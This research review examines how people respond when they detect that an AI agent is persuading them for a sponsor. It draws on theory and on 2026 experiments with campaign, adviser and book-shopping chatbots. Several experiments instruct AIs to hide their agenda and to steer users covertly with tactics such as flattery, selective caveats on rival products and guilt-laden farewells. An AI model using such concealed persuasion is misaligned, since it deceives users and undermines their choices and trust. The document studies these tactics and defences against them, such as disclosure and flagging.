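# How users react when they notice that an AI agent is trying to persuade them

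## What changes when a person notices an attempt to persuade them

AI agents are programs that run on large language models, talk with people and increasingly carry out tasks for them. Many only do what the user asks, but some also serve an operator or sponsor. Goal-driven persuasion is an agent's attempt to move a user toward an outcome that its operator or sponsor wants, whether or not the user wants it. Detection is the user's recognition that the agent is pursuing such a goal, either unaided or because of a notice.

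In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked frequent e-book readers in the United States to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. Most of the readers had help from a shopping chatbot. Each chatbot search returned five books, one of which the researchers had randomly designated as sponsored. In several versions of the experiment, they also instructed the chatbot to persuade readers to choose the sponsored titles.

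Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer friendship, romance or emotional support. Their makers earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so they gain when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what companions write when a user says goodbye. One reply quoted in the paper is "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing."

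*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 British adults in which a chatbot argued for one of 60 policy positions on behalf of a campaign. The researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence and not to disclose that aim.

In all these cases, what the sponsor wants may also be in the user's interest. The promoted novel may be the one the reader would have enjoyed most, and the campaign's policy may be a good one. The persuasion is still goal-driven, because the agent would have pushed the same novel or policy even if it had not been in the user's interest.

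### Three things a user can detect

A user may notice that they are talking to an AI, that it has a goal, or that it is using a particular tactic. They can notice any one of these without noticing the others, although people often use the word "transparency" for all three.

People can usually tell when they are chatting with an AI. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked participants whom they had been talking to, 98 to 99% said an AI chatbot. The figure was just as high in the group that saw no identity disclosure, meaning a notice that the user is talking to an AI. Nearly 30% of that group mistakenly remembered seeing one. Participants therefore learned little from the disclosure that they did not already know.

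The goal is harder to see, since it sits in instructions that the user never reads. Salvi and colleagues asked readers whether they had perceived any bias or steering, and then asked those who said yes which books the system had favoured. Noticing the bias was much harder than naming the promoted books. Among readers who reported bias after a chatbot had promoted books without any attempt at subtlety, about 80% of the books they named were sponsored.

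Readers may notice that a book is sponsored without noticing the tactics used to promote it. The chatbots in the book experiment praised sponsored titles lavishly, but they also attached caveats and warnings to unsponsored ones more often, by 55 percentage points, and described many of those in flat, perfunctory terms. A reader who sees a "Sponsored" label knows that somebody paid to promote that book, but can't tell from the label that the lukewarm sentence about a rival book is part of the same effort. Salvi and colleagues suspect that many of their readers registered the label without connecting it to the chatbot's arguments. They did not test this hypothesis, though it fits the label's design, which marks the product but not the conversation around it.

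An intent disclosure goes further than an AI label by telling users what the AI is trying to get them to believe or do, and how. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed one group a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would defend, how it would argue and the order to conceal its purpose. These participants already had reason to suspect persuasion because the researchers had presented the whole conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. Even so, their awareness that someone had tried to persuade them was 0.71 points higher on a seven-point scale than that of participants who had read only that the content was AI-generated. Because the card revealed both the goal and the tactic, the experiment cannot separate the effects of knowing each.

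### The persuasion knowledge model

Consumer psychologists studied how people recognise persuasion decades before chatbots ran on large language models. Most of them start from the model Friestad and Wright proposed in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994). Friestad and Wright objected that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics and about how to cope with them. Their model has two active parties, an agent and a target. In this literature, "agent" means any persuader, human or corporate, and the target is the person the agent is trying to persuade.

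The agent plans a persuasion attempt using what it knows about the subject, the target and how persuasion works. The target sees only the outward part, such as the advertisement or the sales talk, and has to infer the rest using three kinds of belief. Topic knowledge is about the thing under discussion, such as what a good thriller is like or what a fair price would be. Agent knowledge is about the persuader's character, competence and aims. Persuasion knowledge includes beliefs about which tactics exist, what each is supposed to do to a person's attention, emotions or trust, whether it works, and whether it is fair.

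People can substitute one of these kinds of belief for another to some extent. A shopper who has read three of an author's novels can check a chatbot's praise against memory, while one who is new to the genre has to rely on a sense of how sales talk works. Chen Xing's *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)* lists this substitution among the model's conditions. People learn about persuasion throughout their lives, from experience and from other people, so children know less about it than adults, and a tactic that works one year may stop working a few years later. It also follows that a new kind of persuader has an advantage while its audience is still learning to recognize its tactics.

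After interpreting the attempt, the target copes with it, which means managing the encounter to serve their own goals. These goals vary between people and from day to day. One shopper wants an accurate opinion of the product, while another cares more about judging the seller, perhaps because they expect to make many more purchases. Some people also want practice at handling salespeople.

The part of the model that matters most for detection is what Friestad and Wright called the change of meaning. Suppose a shop assistant tells a customer that a coat suits her. She takes it as a friendly remark and feels pleased. Then it occurs to her that the assistant works on commission. The remark is the same, and may even be true, but she now responds to it as a sales tactic. Later researchers would say she has inferred an ulterior motive, meaning she has concluded that the assistant said it to serve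 a hidden interest. People who have persuasion knowledge do not always make this inference, as *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)* reports of an experiment with salespeople.

The same thing can happen to the sentences that agents produce. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" is affectionate from a friend, but it reads differently to someone who understands that the app's maker profits from the extra minutes. The caveats in the book experiment are another example. Advisers who mention drawbacks tend to seem honest, so a chatbot's warning that a novel drags in the middle could well make a reader trust the chatbot more. Once the reader sees that the warnings fall mainly on books nobody has paid to promote, they become evidence that the chatbot is not being candid. For this reversal to happen, the reader has to know the chatbot's goal and connect it with the warning; knowing only that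 it is an AI would not be enough.

A person who recognises persuasion may still accept it. Friestad and Wright wrote that people use marketers' attempts to refine their attitudes toward both the products and the marketers, and a refined attitude may be more favourable. A target may admire a well-made pitch or think the tactic fair. A shopper who sees that the chatbot is trying to sell a book may still learn from it that the book exists, decide that it sounds good, and buy it. This makes experiments harder to interpret. When a participant detects the goal and still picks the sponsored book, the persuasion may have worked despite what the participant knew, or the participant may have used that knowledge and found the book worth having. The choice is the same in both cases, so researchers need further evidence to tell them apart, such as what people thought while choosing or how they judge the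 book later.

After three decades, the model is still the standard reference, though it has acknowledged gaps. In *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, Isaac and Calder (2025) credit this research with examining effects relevant to advertising in traditional media, but find it weaker at explaining why those effects occur. They suggest looking to dual-process theories, which distinguish careful weighing of arguments from quick judgement based on surface cues. Under these theories, a user might have all the persuasion knowledge needed but not use it, because the conversation is easy and pleasant and gives no reason to stop and think. Isaac and Calder also want the research to move beyond traditional advertising to content marketing, which promotes through useful or entertaining material. A chatbot's advice resembles content marketing more than it resembles traditional advertising.

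*Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) raises a different objection. Friestad and Wright had human persuaders in mind, but a generative agent can take on a new personality at an operator's instruction or retrieve large amounts of information mid-conversation. The paper proposes a new model centred on what the agent knows. Users perhaps face a more basic difficulty in judging the persuader's aims. With a car dealer, they can draw on a lifetime of experience with dealers, but a chatbot's manner is a poor guide to its aims, and the aims that matter are usually those of a company that takes no visible part in the conversation.

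### Reactance

Persuasion knowledge, as Friestad and Wright describe it, starts from beliefs and is mostly an unemotional process of reinterpretation. Reactance is arguably more emotional, and the theory of it starts from a motive. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people regard certain actions and opinions as theirs to choose, and that a threat to such a freedom arouses an urge to restore it.

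Rosenberg, Coulson, Falco and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Tread on Me*, describe how reactance develops. A person must first believe they have a freedom, which requires being aware of it and feeling able to exercise it. Something then removes or threatens that freedom, and attempts at social influence count as threats. Reactance, an uncomfortable state, follows, and it is stronger when the threat is severe or the person perceives a strong intent to persuade. The person then tries to restore the freedom. They can do so directly by doing the forbidden thing, which researchers call a boomerang effect. For example, underage college students drank more after the legal drinking age rose from 18 to 21. People can also restore the freedom indirectly by encouraging others to do the forbidden thing, or relieve the discomfort by becoming hostile toward the source of the threat. The restricted option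 often becomes more attractive too.

In this theory, perceiving an intent to persuade can provoke reactance. A polite agent with a hidden sponsor may provoke none until someone exposes the sponsor, and its earlier politeness does not help it after that. An agent with no hidden goal can also provoke reactance by being bossy, since messages full of "must" and "should" provoke more of it than messages that use "perhaps" and "maybe". Even a kindness can provoke reactance if the recipient feels pressed to return it. A companion that pleads with a user to stay puts pressure on the user's freedom to leave, whether or not the user has thought about the firm's revenue.

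Brehm doubted that anyone could measure reactance directly, and early researchers inferred it from its effects, such as boomerang effects. In 2005, Dillard and Shen measured it directly. They gave people health messages that varied in how much they respected the reader's freedom to choose, then measured how angry the readers felt and had them list their thoughts. Of the four models they compared, the one that best fit the data was one in which anger and negative thoughts intertwine in a single state. A later comparison of measures and a meta-analysis by Rains (2013) supported this model. Researchers still argue over how to score the thoughts. A rival ten-item questionnaire, the Salzburg State Reactance Scale, also measures aggressive intentions and covers situations other than persuasion.

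Dillard and Shen's definition of reactance requires anger as well as disagreement. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, participants who had read the chatbot's instructions argued back more in their own minds, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, but their anger stayed near the bottom of its scale. By Dillard and Shen's definition, this looks like persuasion knowledge with little reactance. People's responses to AI companions were closer to reactance. De Freitas and colleagues found that anger was one of two drivers that kept people typing after manipulative farewells, along with curiosity. Salvi and colleagues also describe reactance in some readers who gave up their chosen book after learning about the sponsorship. That may be right, but a calm reader who now thinks less of the advice would also give up the book, so the choice alone is not enough to identify reactance.

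### Trust

People who notice an agent's goal may also change their opinion of the agent, and this change can outlast the conversation. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control it. A shopper who takes a chatbot's advice about books she has not read trusts it in this sense. The paper attributes this willingness partly to a general readiness to trust and partly to three judgements about the other party.

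Ability is competence within some domain. Benevolence is the belief that the other party wants to do one good, "aside from an egocentric profit motive". Integrity is the belief that the other party keeps to principles one finds acceptable, and people judge it partly by whether words and actions match. These judgements can change separately. A shopper who finds out about the sponsor has no new reason to doubt the chatbot's knowledge of novels, but she has good reason to doubt its benevolence, because she now knows about the profit motive. Whether she should also doubt its integrity depends on whether it announced the sponsorship at the outset, in keeping with its actions, or posed as a neutral adviser. Which judgement has suffered will matter for trust repair, the attempt to win trust back after a breach.

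Mayer and colleagues also expected the weights to shift over time. Early in a relationship, people have little evidence of the other party's benevolence toward them, so integrity counts for more. Benevolence gains weight as the relationship develops. If that carries over to machines, trust in a shopping chatbot used once depends mainly on its honesty, while trust in a companion chatbot used for two years would suffer more if users discovered that its affection served a retention target. The pattern may not carry over, because the model concerns people in organisations and assumes that the truster sees the trusted party as having a will of their own. Only some users see a chatbot that way.

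They also distinguish trust from predictability and cooperation. A boss who reliably punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but nobody trusts him with bad news. People also cooperate with parties they distrust when little is at stake or no alternative is available. A user who keeps working with an agent after discovering its goal may therefore have already stopped trusting it.

### Three views of what detection does

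Suppose a shopper realises that a publisher is paying for a chatbot's recommendation of a novel. If noticing protects users, she gives the praise less weight, considers the other books more fairly, and buys the novel only if it still seems the best choice. If users seldom notice persuasion, most shoppers will buy the novel believing they found it for themselves, and even she may not notice that the chatbot's caveats put her off the alternatives. If noticing also has drawbacks, she may turn down a novel she would have loved, stop believing the chatbot even when its advice is sound, and think worse of the shop that uses it.

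## The view that users who see the goal protect themselves

On this view, goal-driven persuasion depends on secrecy. Most adults have dealt with salespeople, canvassers and advertisers for years and know how to discount claims from someone with an interest in the outcome. If they don't discount what an AI agent tells them, it is because they don't realise that anyone has such an interest. Once they find out, they can use the skills they already have. If this is right, then among people who have the same conversation with the same agent, those who know its goal should move less toward it, which experimenters can test. Protecting users also looks easy on this view, since a clear notice might be enough.

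Tests of the prediction on AI chatbots are recent, but psychologists have run close equivalents with speeches, essays and advertisements since the early 1960s.

### Warnings and advertising disclosures

In a forewarning experiment, researchers tell some participants that they are about to receive a message that opposes their opinion, or that its author wants to change their minds. Other participants get the message without the warning, and the researchers compare the two groups' opinions afterwards. Benoit pooled 12 such experiments in 1998 and found that the message persuaded the warned participants less. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, give his average correlation between warning and resistance as .18. If the two groups are equal in size, their opinions differ by about 0.37 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of opinion among participants).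 By the usual conventions, that is a small to medium effect.

Wood and Quinn collected a larger set of experiments. In 14 of 17 comparisons between warned and unwarned people who received the same message, the warned people agreed with it less. The effect ranged from almost nothing to more than one and a half standard deviations, and its size depended largely on whether the topic affected the listener personally. In an experiment that Petty and Cacioppo published in 1979, a warning cut agreement by 1.32 standard deviations among people with a personal stake in the issue and by only 0.17 among people without one. In five of the six experiments that varied personal stakes, warnings reduced agreement more among people with a stake.

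Resistance also seems to take effort. When Chen and colleagues (1992) warned people and then let them wait for the message, agreement fell by about one and a half standard deviations. The resistance disappeared when they distracted people during the wait. Warned people probably use the time to rehearse reasons for their own opinion and prepare objections. If so, a warning protects only people with attention to spare, which someone half-watching television while chatting with a shopping assistant may not have.

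People who are warned often still move toward the message, but less than they would have without the warning. In a 1986 experiment by Fukada, warned people ended up 0.54 standard deviations below unwarned listeners, but 0.85 above people who had heard no message. A warning can also move people toward the message's position before they hear it. Wood and Quinn found shifts of 0.42 standard deviations when the warning mentioned an intent to persuade along with the topic and position, and 0.22 when it gave only the topic and position. They suggest that people who expect to lose an argument agree in advance to avoid feeling gullible. These early shifts tend to vanish if the experimenter cancels the message, and they do not seem to make the message more persuasive when it comes. Still, a researcher who measured opinions after showing a notice but before the conversation could conclude that the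 notice had backfired.

A related technique, inoculation, goes beyond a warning by first showing people a weakened version of the arguments they will face, so that they can practice answering them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains that put the pooled effects of inoculation and forewarning at about 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations, close to Benoit's figure.

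Research on advertising suggests the same. In *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace*, Eisend and Tarrahi (2021) reviewed the studies that followed Friestad and Wright's model. They note that in most of these studies, people who draw on more persuasion knowledge do more to cope with a persuasion attempt and think less well of what marketers do, although results vary considerably.

The closest research to the case of an AI agent with a sponsor is on sponsored content, such as brand placements in films, advertorials and paid blog posts. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers that compared people who saw a disclosure with people who did not. Disclosure made people more likely to recognise the content as advertising and to understand that it was meant to persuade (a correlation of .26 for each). Resistance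 rose less (.11), and opinions of the brand (−.11) and the credibility of the source or message (−.13) fell slightly. Intentions to buy the product or otherwise favour the brand hardly changed (−.02, statistically indistinguishable from zero). On this evidence, people who see a disclosure become warier, but it is much less clear that they act differently.

Eisend and colleagues also distinguished recognising an advertisement from understanding that it is meant to persuade. In their statistical model, recognition was associated with better memory of the brand but had no detectable effect on people's opinion of it, while understanding was associated with a lower opinion (a total effect of −.33, against −.02 for recognition). The model rests on correlations, so it cannot establish that understanding caused the lower opinion. Disclosures that named the persuasive intent raised understanding more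 than other disclosures did (.45 against .20), though only six of the 63 estimates came from disclosures that did so. Disclosure raised recognition of advertising by only .02 among children and adolescents, compared with .30 among adults.

A defender of the view could therefore predict that a notice that only labels something as an advertisement or an AI will do little to reduce its influence, and that a notice that states the aim will do more. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested both kinds of notice in a single experiment.

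### Showing people a campaign chatbot's instructions

Their 1,500 participants came from the online panel Prolific, with quotas for sex, age and party. Each participant read one of the 60 policy positions and rated it on three scales from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the three ratings. The participant then exchanged two to six rounds of messages with the chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.6 Terra, and rated the position again.

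One group saw a plain chat window. A second group first saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and a statement that they would be talking to a chatbot. A banner above and below the messages then repeated this. The third group's card also showed the chatbot's goal and instructions, and its banner read "this AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." Both of these groups had to stay on the card for at least ten seconds. The server that ran the chatbot never received participants' group assignments, so the chatbot could not argue differently with people who knew its goal.

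Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the group with no disclosure, 13.1 points in the group with the AI label, and 6.3 points in the group that saw the instructions. After adjustment for starting opinions and for the policy, the label made a difference of 0.06 points. The data are precise enough to rule out an effect larger than about two points in either direction, so the label had no meaningful effect. Showing people the instructions cut the shift by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3).

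The AI label failed even though 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it afterwards. It probably failed because nearly everyone knew without it that they were talking to a chatbot. The label also did not make people more aware of an attempt to persuade them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude from earlier work by Boerman, Willemsen and van der Aa (2017) on Facebook posts that disclosure changes responses when it tells people about an intent they were unaware of, but adds little when the intent is obvious.

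They also cite two earlier null results on AI identity. Gallegos and colleagues (2026) found that labelling written persuasive messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that persuasion in dialogue was similar whether people believed they were talking to an AI or to a human. None of these findings shows that AI labels are useless everywhere. In a social media feed, for instance, a label may be the only way for readers to know who or what produced a post. The null results also don't contradict the view that detection protects users, because someone can know that an agent is an AI without having detected its goal.

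The people who saw the instructions reacted much as Friestad and Wright would expect. They were more aware of the persuasion and argued back more in their heads. They also rated the conversation as more manipulative, by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale, and felt about five points colder toward the chatbot on a scale of 0 to 100. Self-reports of silent counterarguing are easy to doubt, but the chat logs provide supporting evidence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr searched participants' messages for phrases such as "not convinced" and "I doubt". They found at least one in 15.5% of conversations in the group that had seen the instructions, compared with 7.1% in the group with no disclosure and 7.5% in the group with the label.

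Anger stayed low throughout. On a seven-point scale, it was 0.13 points higher with the instructions than with the label, which is not statistically significant. The difference from the group with no disclosure was 0.15 points, which is statistically significant, but the researchers had not committed to testing that difference in advance. People who had opposed the policy from the start were angrier and argued back more than its supporters, but there was no clear sign that the disclosure affected anger or arguing back differently in the two groups. This is about the best result for the view, since participants became more critical without becoming upset. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen no disclosure, so they did not protect themselves by cutting the conversation short.

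People who saw the chatbot's instructions also judged the campaign behind it more harshly than those who saw only the AI label. They rated its methods 0.34 points less acceptable on a seven-point scale. They were also more willing to penalise it, by 0.35 points on a scale that asked, among other things, whether such organisations were untrustworthy and should be held publicly accountable. These differences were modest, and even after reading that the campaign had told its chatbot to conceal its purpose, participants on average still rated its approach slightly on the acceptable side, at around 4.5.

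The estimated effect of the intent disclosure was protective for all 60 policies, but this is weaker evidence than 60 separate successes would be, because the statistical model pulls each policy's estimate toward the overall average. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose policies on which an earlier experiment had found chatbots to be especially persuasive. When they split the policies in half by how persuadable people had been, the disclosure reduced the shift by 6.2 points in the less persuadable half and by 7.6 in the other, so the choice of policies probably does not explain the effect. If anything, the headline figure understates the effect on people who noticed the disclosure. Only 79% of those who saw the instructions remembered them later, and the estimated reduction for people who registered the disclosure is 8.6 points.

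A harder problem is that the card disclosed the goal and the method together with the order to hide that goal, and the order may have mattered a good deal. A user who reads all three learns that the campaign is dishonest, as well as what it wants. An honest campaign would have no such order to reveal, so a notice that said only "this chatbot will try to win your support for the policy" might reduce persuasion by less than half. Only an experiment that varied the parts of the card separately could settle this.

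Participants who saw no disclosure still knew that they were hearing from a campaign, and many noticed the persuasion. Their average awareness of it was about 4.6 on the seven-point scale, above the midpoint, yet they moved by 12.6 points. Reading the instructions raised awareness to about 5.2 and halved the shift. It seems that a general idea that someone wants to persuade them gives people little protection, and that they become resistant when the aim is stated plainly and a banner keeps it in view throughout the conversation. This fits the suggestion from dual-process theories that people can have persuasion knowledge and not use it. It also means that seeing the goal clearly enough to be protected may require more than the view's supporters tend to assume.

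Researchers also don't know whether the effect would last. Participants saw the card once, in a study, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that it may become less effective as people get used to it. In advertising research, Eisend and colleagues found that the damage disclosures did to opinions of the brand shrank over the years covered by the papers they analyzed, while the effect on persuasion knowledge held steady. This could mean that people keep noticing disclosures but gradually stop minding what they reveal.

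### Flagging an adviser's tactics as it uses them

People who were persuaded less in the campaign experiment were not necessarily better off, because the policy may have been good and the chatbot's arguments sound. Smith and colleagues studied a chatbot that posed as an ordinary adviser while steering people toward a harmful outcome, so being persuaded less was plainly in the user's interest. If someone asked about managing money, for example, the chatbot's advice would drift toward high-risk decisions.

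The 488 participants, all in the United States, first rated how true they thought each of eight statements was, from 0 to 100, and how confident they were. The researchers then offered each person a few topics on which their ratings had been low, and the person picked the one they would be most likely to ask a chatbot about. The researchers instructed the adviser, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, never to reveal its agenda, to vary its approach and to back off when the user resisted. Before each reply it made a plan, in which it could choose one of 17 tactics, such as flattery, scarcity or an appeal to authority, and one of five hidden incentives. Each participant sent it seven to ten messages.

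Of the 488 participants, 238 used DISARM, an interface that the researchers had built to expose the manipulation as it happened. The other 250 chatted without it. After the adviser's third reply, a notice in the middle of the DISARM screen warned that the chatbot could be manipulative. It named the kind of pressure in the latest reply (emotional, cognitive or social) and marked the earlier replies that had used a tactic. From then on, each manipulative reply carried a small tag. Clicking a tag highlighted the relevant phrase and showed the name of the tactic, a sentence on how it might be working on the user, and the hidden incentive it might serve. A summary of the whole conversation was available in the corner.

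In 12 interviews about an early version of the adviser, people used the short tags attached to messages most and mostly ignored a detailed side panel. One participant, who had sensed some pressure from the adviser but couldn't tell how it worked, said the tags "made it more apparent." Such vague unease is probably common, and a flag can turn it into something a person can act on. The early version was also so heavy-handed that people often saw through it without help, and the researchers made it subtler for the main experiment.

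Without the flags, participants' beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points toward the one the adviser was promoting. With the flags, they moved 3.3 points, which is 78% less. After allowing for differences between topics, the gap was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3), or about half a standard deviation. That is somewhat larger than the pooled effects of forewarning and inoculation, and there was no evidence that it depended on the topic. The flags had this effect even though participants had already read three of the adviser's replies before the first flag appeared. Detection partway through a conversation can evidently still protect people, at least from a goal that is bad for them.

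People's confidence in their beliefs rose by about 11 points in both groups, even though the adviser had shifted the beliefs of people without the flags and hardly changed those of people who had them.

The 78% reduction here and the reduction of about half in the campaign experiment do not show that flagging tactics works better than stating a goal, because the two experiments differ in too many other ways. Smith and colleagues' adviser had a harmful aim and used emotional pressure, whereas the campaign chatbot relied on facts and evidence, and a person who knows the goal has less reason to reject a fact than a piece of flattery. DISARM's users also got the initial warning, the tags, the explanations and the summary together, so the experiment cannot show which of these protected them.

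The flags changed what people thought of the adviser as well as what they believed. The researchers collected the ratings below, which are averages on scales from 1 to 7, before telling anyone the truth about the adviser.

| Rating | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| Ethical | 4.59 | 2.81 |
| Sincere | 4.51 | 2.89 |
| Reliable | 4.78 | 3.23 |
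| Capable | 5.09 | 4.09 |
| The advice was accurate | 4.91 | 3.76 |
| The advice was well-rounded | 4.54 | 3.20 |
| The advice was biased | 4.30 | 5.55 |
| The advice was helpful | 4.74 | 3.70 |
| I plan to act on at least some of it | 4.24 | 3.23 |

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's distinction between ability, benevolence and integrity helps interpret these numbers. Ratings of the adviser's ethics, sincerity, reliability and intentions fell furthest, each by at least 1.5 points, as one would expect when people discover a hidden motive. But its perceived capability also dropped by a full point. Either people thought it less competent because they disapproved of it morally, or they reasoned that an adviser working against them could not be giving good advice.

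The interface had told these users that the adviser was manipulative, so when they called it biased and insincere, they were partly repeating what they had read. The belief ratings have a similar but weaker problem. Wood and Quinn's work suggests that people dislike looking gullible, so participants who know that the adviser was trying to manipulate them may be reluctant to admit that they changed their minds. Neither AI experiment can rule this out. However, the campaign chat logs are evidence against it as a full explanation, because those participants explicitly disagreed during the conversation, before anyone asked whether their opinions had changed.

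At the end, the researchers told both groups that the adviser had used manipulative tactics and what its hidden incentive had been. Ratings of the advice fell in both groups, and ratings of accuracy, balance and bias changed more among people who had not received flags, who were less likely to have known already. Even after this explanation, though, they rated the advice as more accurate than people who had received flags did (3.9 against 3.2) and were more inclined to act on it (3.6 against 2.8). For sponsored content, by contrast, Eisend and colleagues found that disclosures shown afterwards damaged opinions of the brand more than those shown earlier. The comparisons are not quite parallel, because DISARM's users had received both the flags and the final explanation, but the result still favours telling people during the conversation. Smith and colleagues did not ask participants to rate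 the original statement again after the explanation, so it is unknown how much of the 15.3-point shift would have remained.

Trust in AI assistants in general also fell in both groups. Over the course of the study, agreement that AI assistants are honest about what they are trying to do dropped from 5.0 to 4.5 among people who didn't see the flags and from 4.8 to 4.3 among people who did. Both groups became less willing to act on an AI's advice without checking it. The groups clearly differed only in their belief that AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind, which fell from 4.6 to 4.2 among people who saw the flags and hardly changed among the others. Smith and colleagues conclude that talking to a manipulative agent lowers trust in AI whether or not users see disclosures. Their data do not quite establish this, because they took the final measurement after telling everyone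 about the manipulation. That explanation could have caused most of the decline, and the study had no comparison group that talked to an honest adviser.

Several features of the set-up probably favoured DISARM. The adviser pursued the kind of harmful goal that had produced the largest belief shifts in earlier work, so there was plenty of influence to remove. Participants had to send at least seven messages, whereas ordinary users can leave when they like. The experiment also took place in one session of about half an hour so, as in the campaign experiment, it is unclear whether people would still read the tags after seeing them for a month.

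The most serious limit is that the flags came from the adviser's own plan, which an operator with a harmful aim would never hand over. A protective interface in everyday use would have to recognise manipulation from the conversation alone. Smith and colleagues tried to build one that did, but two of them independently labelled 100 of the adviser's replies and agreed only moderately, with kappa scores between .35 and .49 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement). A language model given the same task agreed with them hardly more often than chance would produce, with scores between .01 and .11, so the researchers used the plan instead. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could likewise quote their chatbot's real instructions because they had supplied them, and they note that a company's own statement of purpose could be misleading. Both experiments therefore tested what people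 do when they receive an accurate account of the agent's goal. Users without one would have to recognise manipulation from the conversation, which even the researchers often disagreed about.

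## The view that users seldom notice

Defenders of a second view accept that people resist an agent once they see its goal, but argue that few users ever see it. In the experiments where detection protected people, the researchers told participants what the agent was after, and ordinary users rarely get that help. On this view, what users know about salespeople doesn't help them, because nothing prompts them to use it.

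If this view is right, an agent with a hidden sponsor should shift people's choices substantially while few of them report anything wrong. The main test of this is the shopping experiments by Salvi and colleagues, which measured both what people chose and what they said.

### Choosing a book with a sponsored chatbot

The two experiments took place in January and February 2026, with 2,012 people who read e-books at least one or two days a week. Each person picked one book and expected to receive it afterwards. A random draw decided which fifth of the books were sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest, and people choosing at random would have picked one about 20% of the time.

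Some readers used an ordinary search page that showed ten books at a time, with two sponsored ones at the top. The others talked to a chatbot that showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first. There were four versions of the chatbot:

- The neutral chatbot used the catalogue's own descriptions.
- The openly pushy chatbot had instructions to steer readers strongly toward sponsored books and never to mention the sponsorship.
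- The labelled chatbot pushed just as hard, but readers got a warning beforehand that it would promote some books, and each sponsored book carried a "Sponsored" label.
- The covert chatbot had instructions to persuade readers without letting them notice.

The researchers also randomly assigned each chatbot user one of five models, three American (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5) and two Chinese (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2).

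| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy | Kept the book over $1, before debriefing | Kept it after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Openly pushy chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Labelled chatbot | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
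| Covert chatbot | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Talking to a chatbot made little difference in itself. The figure for the search page was not significantly above the 20% expected by chance, and the figure for the neutral chatbot did not differ significantly from it. The figure rose sharply when the chatbot was instructed to persuade. All five models could persuade users, and no two differed significantly within each version.

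The difference of 5.7 points between the labelled and the openly pushy chatbot is not significant either. This does not show that labels do nothing, because the data are compatible with anything from a drop of 15 points to a rise of 4. The comparison is also between two experiments, and the readers who saw labels took part a few weeks after those who did not. Still, more than half of the readers who saw both a warning and a label chose a sponsored book. The warning and label had a much weaker effect than Rauchfleisch and Jungherr got by showing people a chatbot's instructions.

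Persuasion was less effective when the models hid it. Compared with the neutral chatbot, open pushing added 34 percentage points to the share of users choosing a sponsored book, while covert pushing added only 14. To stay inconspicuous, the models described unsponsored books more fully and did less to tie the sponsored one to the reader's tastes. These measured changes in tactics accounted for a little over half of the lost influence. A sponsor who fears exposure can therefore use covert persuasion, lose some sales, and still sell considerably more than one who only pays for the top place in the list.

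### How many readers noticed

The detection accuracy in the table combines readers' answers about whether they had noticed any bias and which books it had favoured. A reader's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and readers who reported no bias scored zero.

With the openly pushy chatbot, 22.3% of readers reported bias. This is a better measure of how many people noticed something than the average accuracy score of 17.9%, which is the 22.3% multiplied by the share of named books that were sponsored (about 80%). Under that score, a reader who named one sponsored book and one unsponsored book would count as half a detection.

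Even that number should be compared with a baseline, because some people will evidently report bias whatever they have seen. About one reader in ten reported bias with the search page, and the books those readers named were sponsored only 24% of the time, close to what guessing would produce. With the covert chatbot, the share reporting bias was not significantly higher than with the search page or the neutral chatbot. But the readers who did report it named sponsored books 68% of the time, so a few of them had clearly noticed real bias.

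The wording of the question may also have hidden some detection. "Bias" is a disapproving word, and a reader who realised that the shop was promoting certain books might think this normal and answer no. The labelled version makes this likely, because every reader in it was warned and shown the labels, yet 60% reported no bias. Some may have overlooked the labels or not connected them to the chatbot's advice, but others may have understood and not considered it bias. The question therefore measures partly whether readers noticed the promotion and partly whether they objected to it. It may also have made some readers suspicious who had not been while they were choosing.

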